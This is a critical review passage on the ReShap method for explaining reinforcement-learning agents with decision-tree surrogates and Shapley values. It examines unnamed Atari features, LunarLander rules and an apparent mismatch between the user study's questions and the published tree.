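The Atari surrogates don't see the screen. A convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, first turns four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers. That is a reduction from 28,224 numbers to 16. The tree then asks questions about these features, such as:

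- Is feature 13 at most 0.81?
- Is feature 7 at most 1.97?
- Is feature 11 at most 20.08?

In one of *ReShap*'s examples, the answers to the tree's questions are no, yes and yes, so the tree selects action 7. Each step is easy to follow, but nobody knows what feature 13 measures. It might reflect the distance to a ghost, the number of pellets on the left, or a mixture of things with no name. The policy is therefore simulatable in Lipton's sense only from the features onwards. The standard design of this feature extractor, with 16 outputs, uses about 128,000 adjustable numbers to compute those features.

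The surrogate may simplify a part of the network that was already simple. The agents come from the Stable-Baselines3 library, whose image agents by default compute each action's score directly as a weighted sum of the extracted features. If *ReShap*'s agents kept this default, the network's last layer already has the same form as logistic regression, with 16 weights and a constant per action, and could be read directly from the network without fitting a surrogate. Logistic regression could then represent the network's choices exactly, so the 74.1% it achieved with PPO on *MsPacman* would be due to imperfect fitting.

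The attributions don't help with this either. In the 2025 experiments, feature 12 contributed most to the PPO agent's decisions in *MsPacman*, and feature 11 to the A2C agent's. Since the order of the features is arbitrary, a second training run could put the same information under a different number. *ReShap* also has a language model write explanations of individual decisions. For the example above, the explanation only restates the tree's conditions, that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs.

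*LunarLander* shows how much named features help the reader. Its eight features are physical quantities, including height, speed, angle and whether each leg touches the ground. One path through the tree copied from PPO fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02, so the lander brakes when it is falling and isn't turning too fast in one direction. A reader can question this rule, for instance because it doesn't include height and would brake even far above the ground. The published drawings stop at three levels, so the full tree may well test height further down.

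The Shapley values also become meaningful here. For all three landers, vertical velocity influences the decision most, as one would expect for a machine that has to land softly.

For the Atari games, one solution is to replace the features, as Kohler and colleagues did by giving their agents a list of the objects on the screen. *ReShap* proposes future work using models that handle both images and language to obtain features with a clear meaning. Any names given to these features would need testing, because a plausible but wrong name would mislead readers more than a number would. If feature 13 seems to measure the distance to the nearest ghost, a researcher could edit the frame to move the ghost and check that the feature changes, then move something else and check that it doesn't.

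### Fifty people and four questions

In *ReShap*'s study, the 50 participants each answered four questions by finding the action a decision tree for *MsPacman* would take given certain feature values. The researchers recorded answers and response times. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). *ReShap* presents these results only as charts and concludes that its surrogates preserve comprehensibility and trust.

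According to *ReShap*, the questions belong to its published tree for the PPO agent, but nobody could have answered them with that tree. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, almost all in the hundreds or thousands. The tree starts with feature 13, for which the questions give no value, and its highlighted path continues with features 7 and 11.

They do fit the tree that Qian and colleagues published in October 2025. Its printed path tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. In the second question, these features are 6,892.513, 765.015 and 6,187.522, so all three conditions hold and the tree selects action 7. In the other three questions, feature 12 is above the first threshold, so the path goes down the other side of the tree.

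The participants therefore almost certainly saw the older tree, which Qian and colleagues had fitted to 36 boundary points. Their paper describes the same kind of study, but with 30 participants who all had training in reinforcement learning. If participants saw the older tree, the results don't measure how well people can read the trees that *ReShap* produces. Repeating the study with the current tree would take little effort, and publishing the tree exactly as participants saw it would prevent such confusion.

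Even with the right tree, the task would test only how well people can follow a tree. Someone who has never heard of Pac-Man could answer the second question by comparing numbers three times. An expert player would have no advantage, because nothing in the question refers to the maze, the pellets or the ghosts.

The trust ratings have a similar weakness, because tracing four paths through a tree doesn't show people how well it plays. *ReShap* also describes a task with paired clips of the network and its copy playing, which would be a better basis for trust, but the rating scale it reports covers only the tree. Without a rating for the network or another surrogate, even a high average would be hard to interpret.

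To test understanding, researchers could show participants a paused game and ask them to predict where Ms. Pac-Man will go next, first without the tree and then with it. If the features have no names, the tree would probably not improve their predictions, because participants could not tell the value of feature 13 from the picture. The same test on the lander, whose features include height and speed, would show whether named features are enough to improve predictions.
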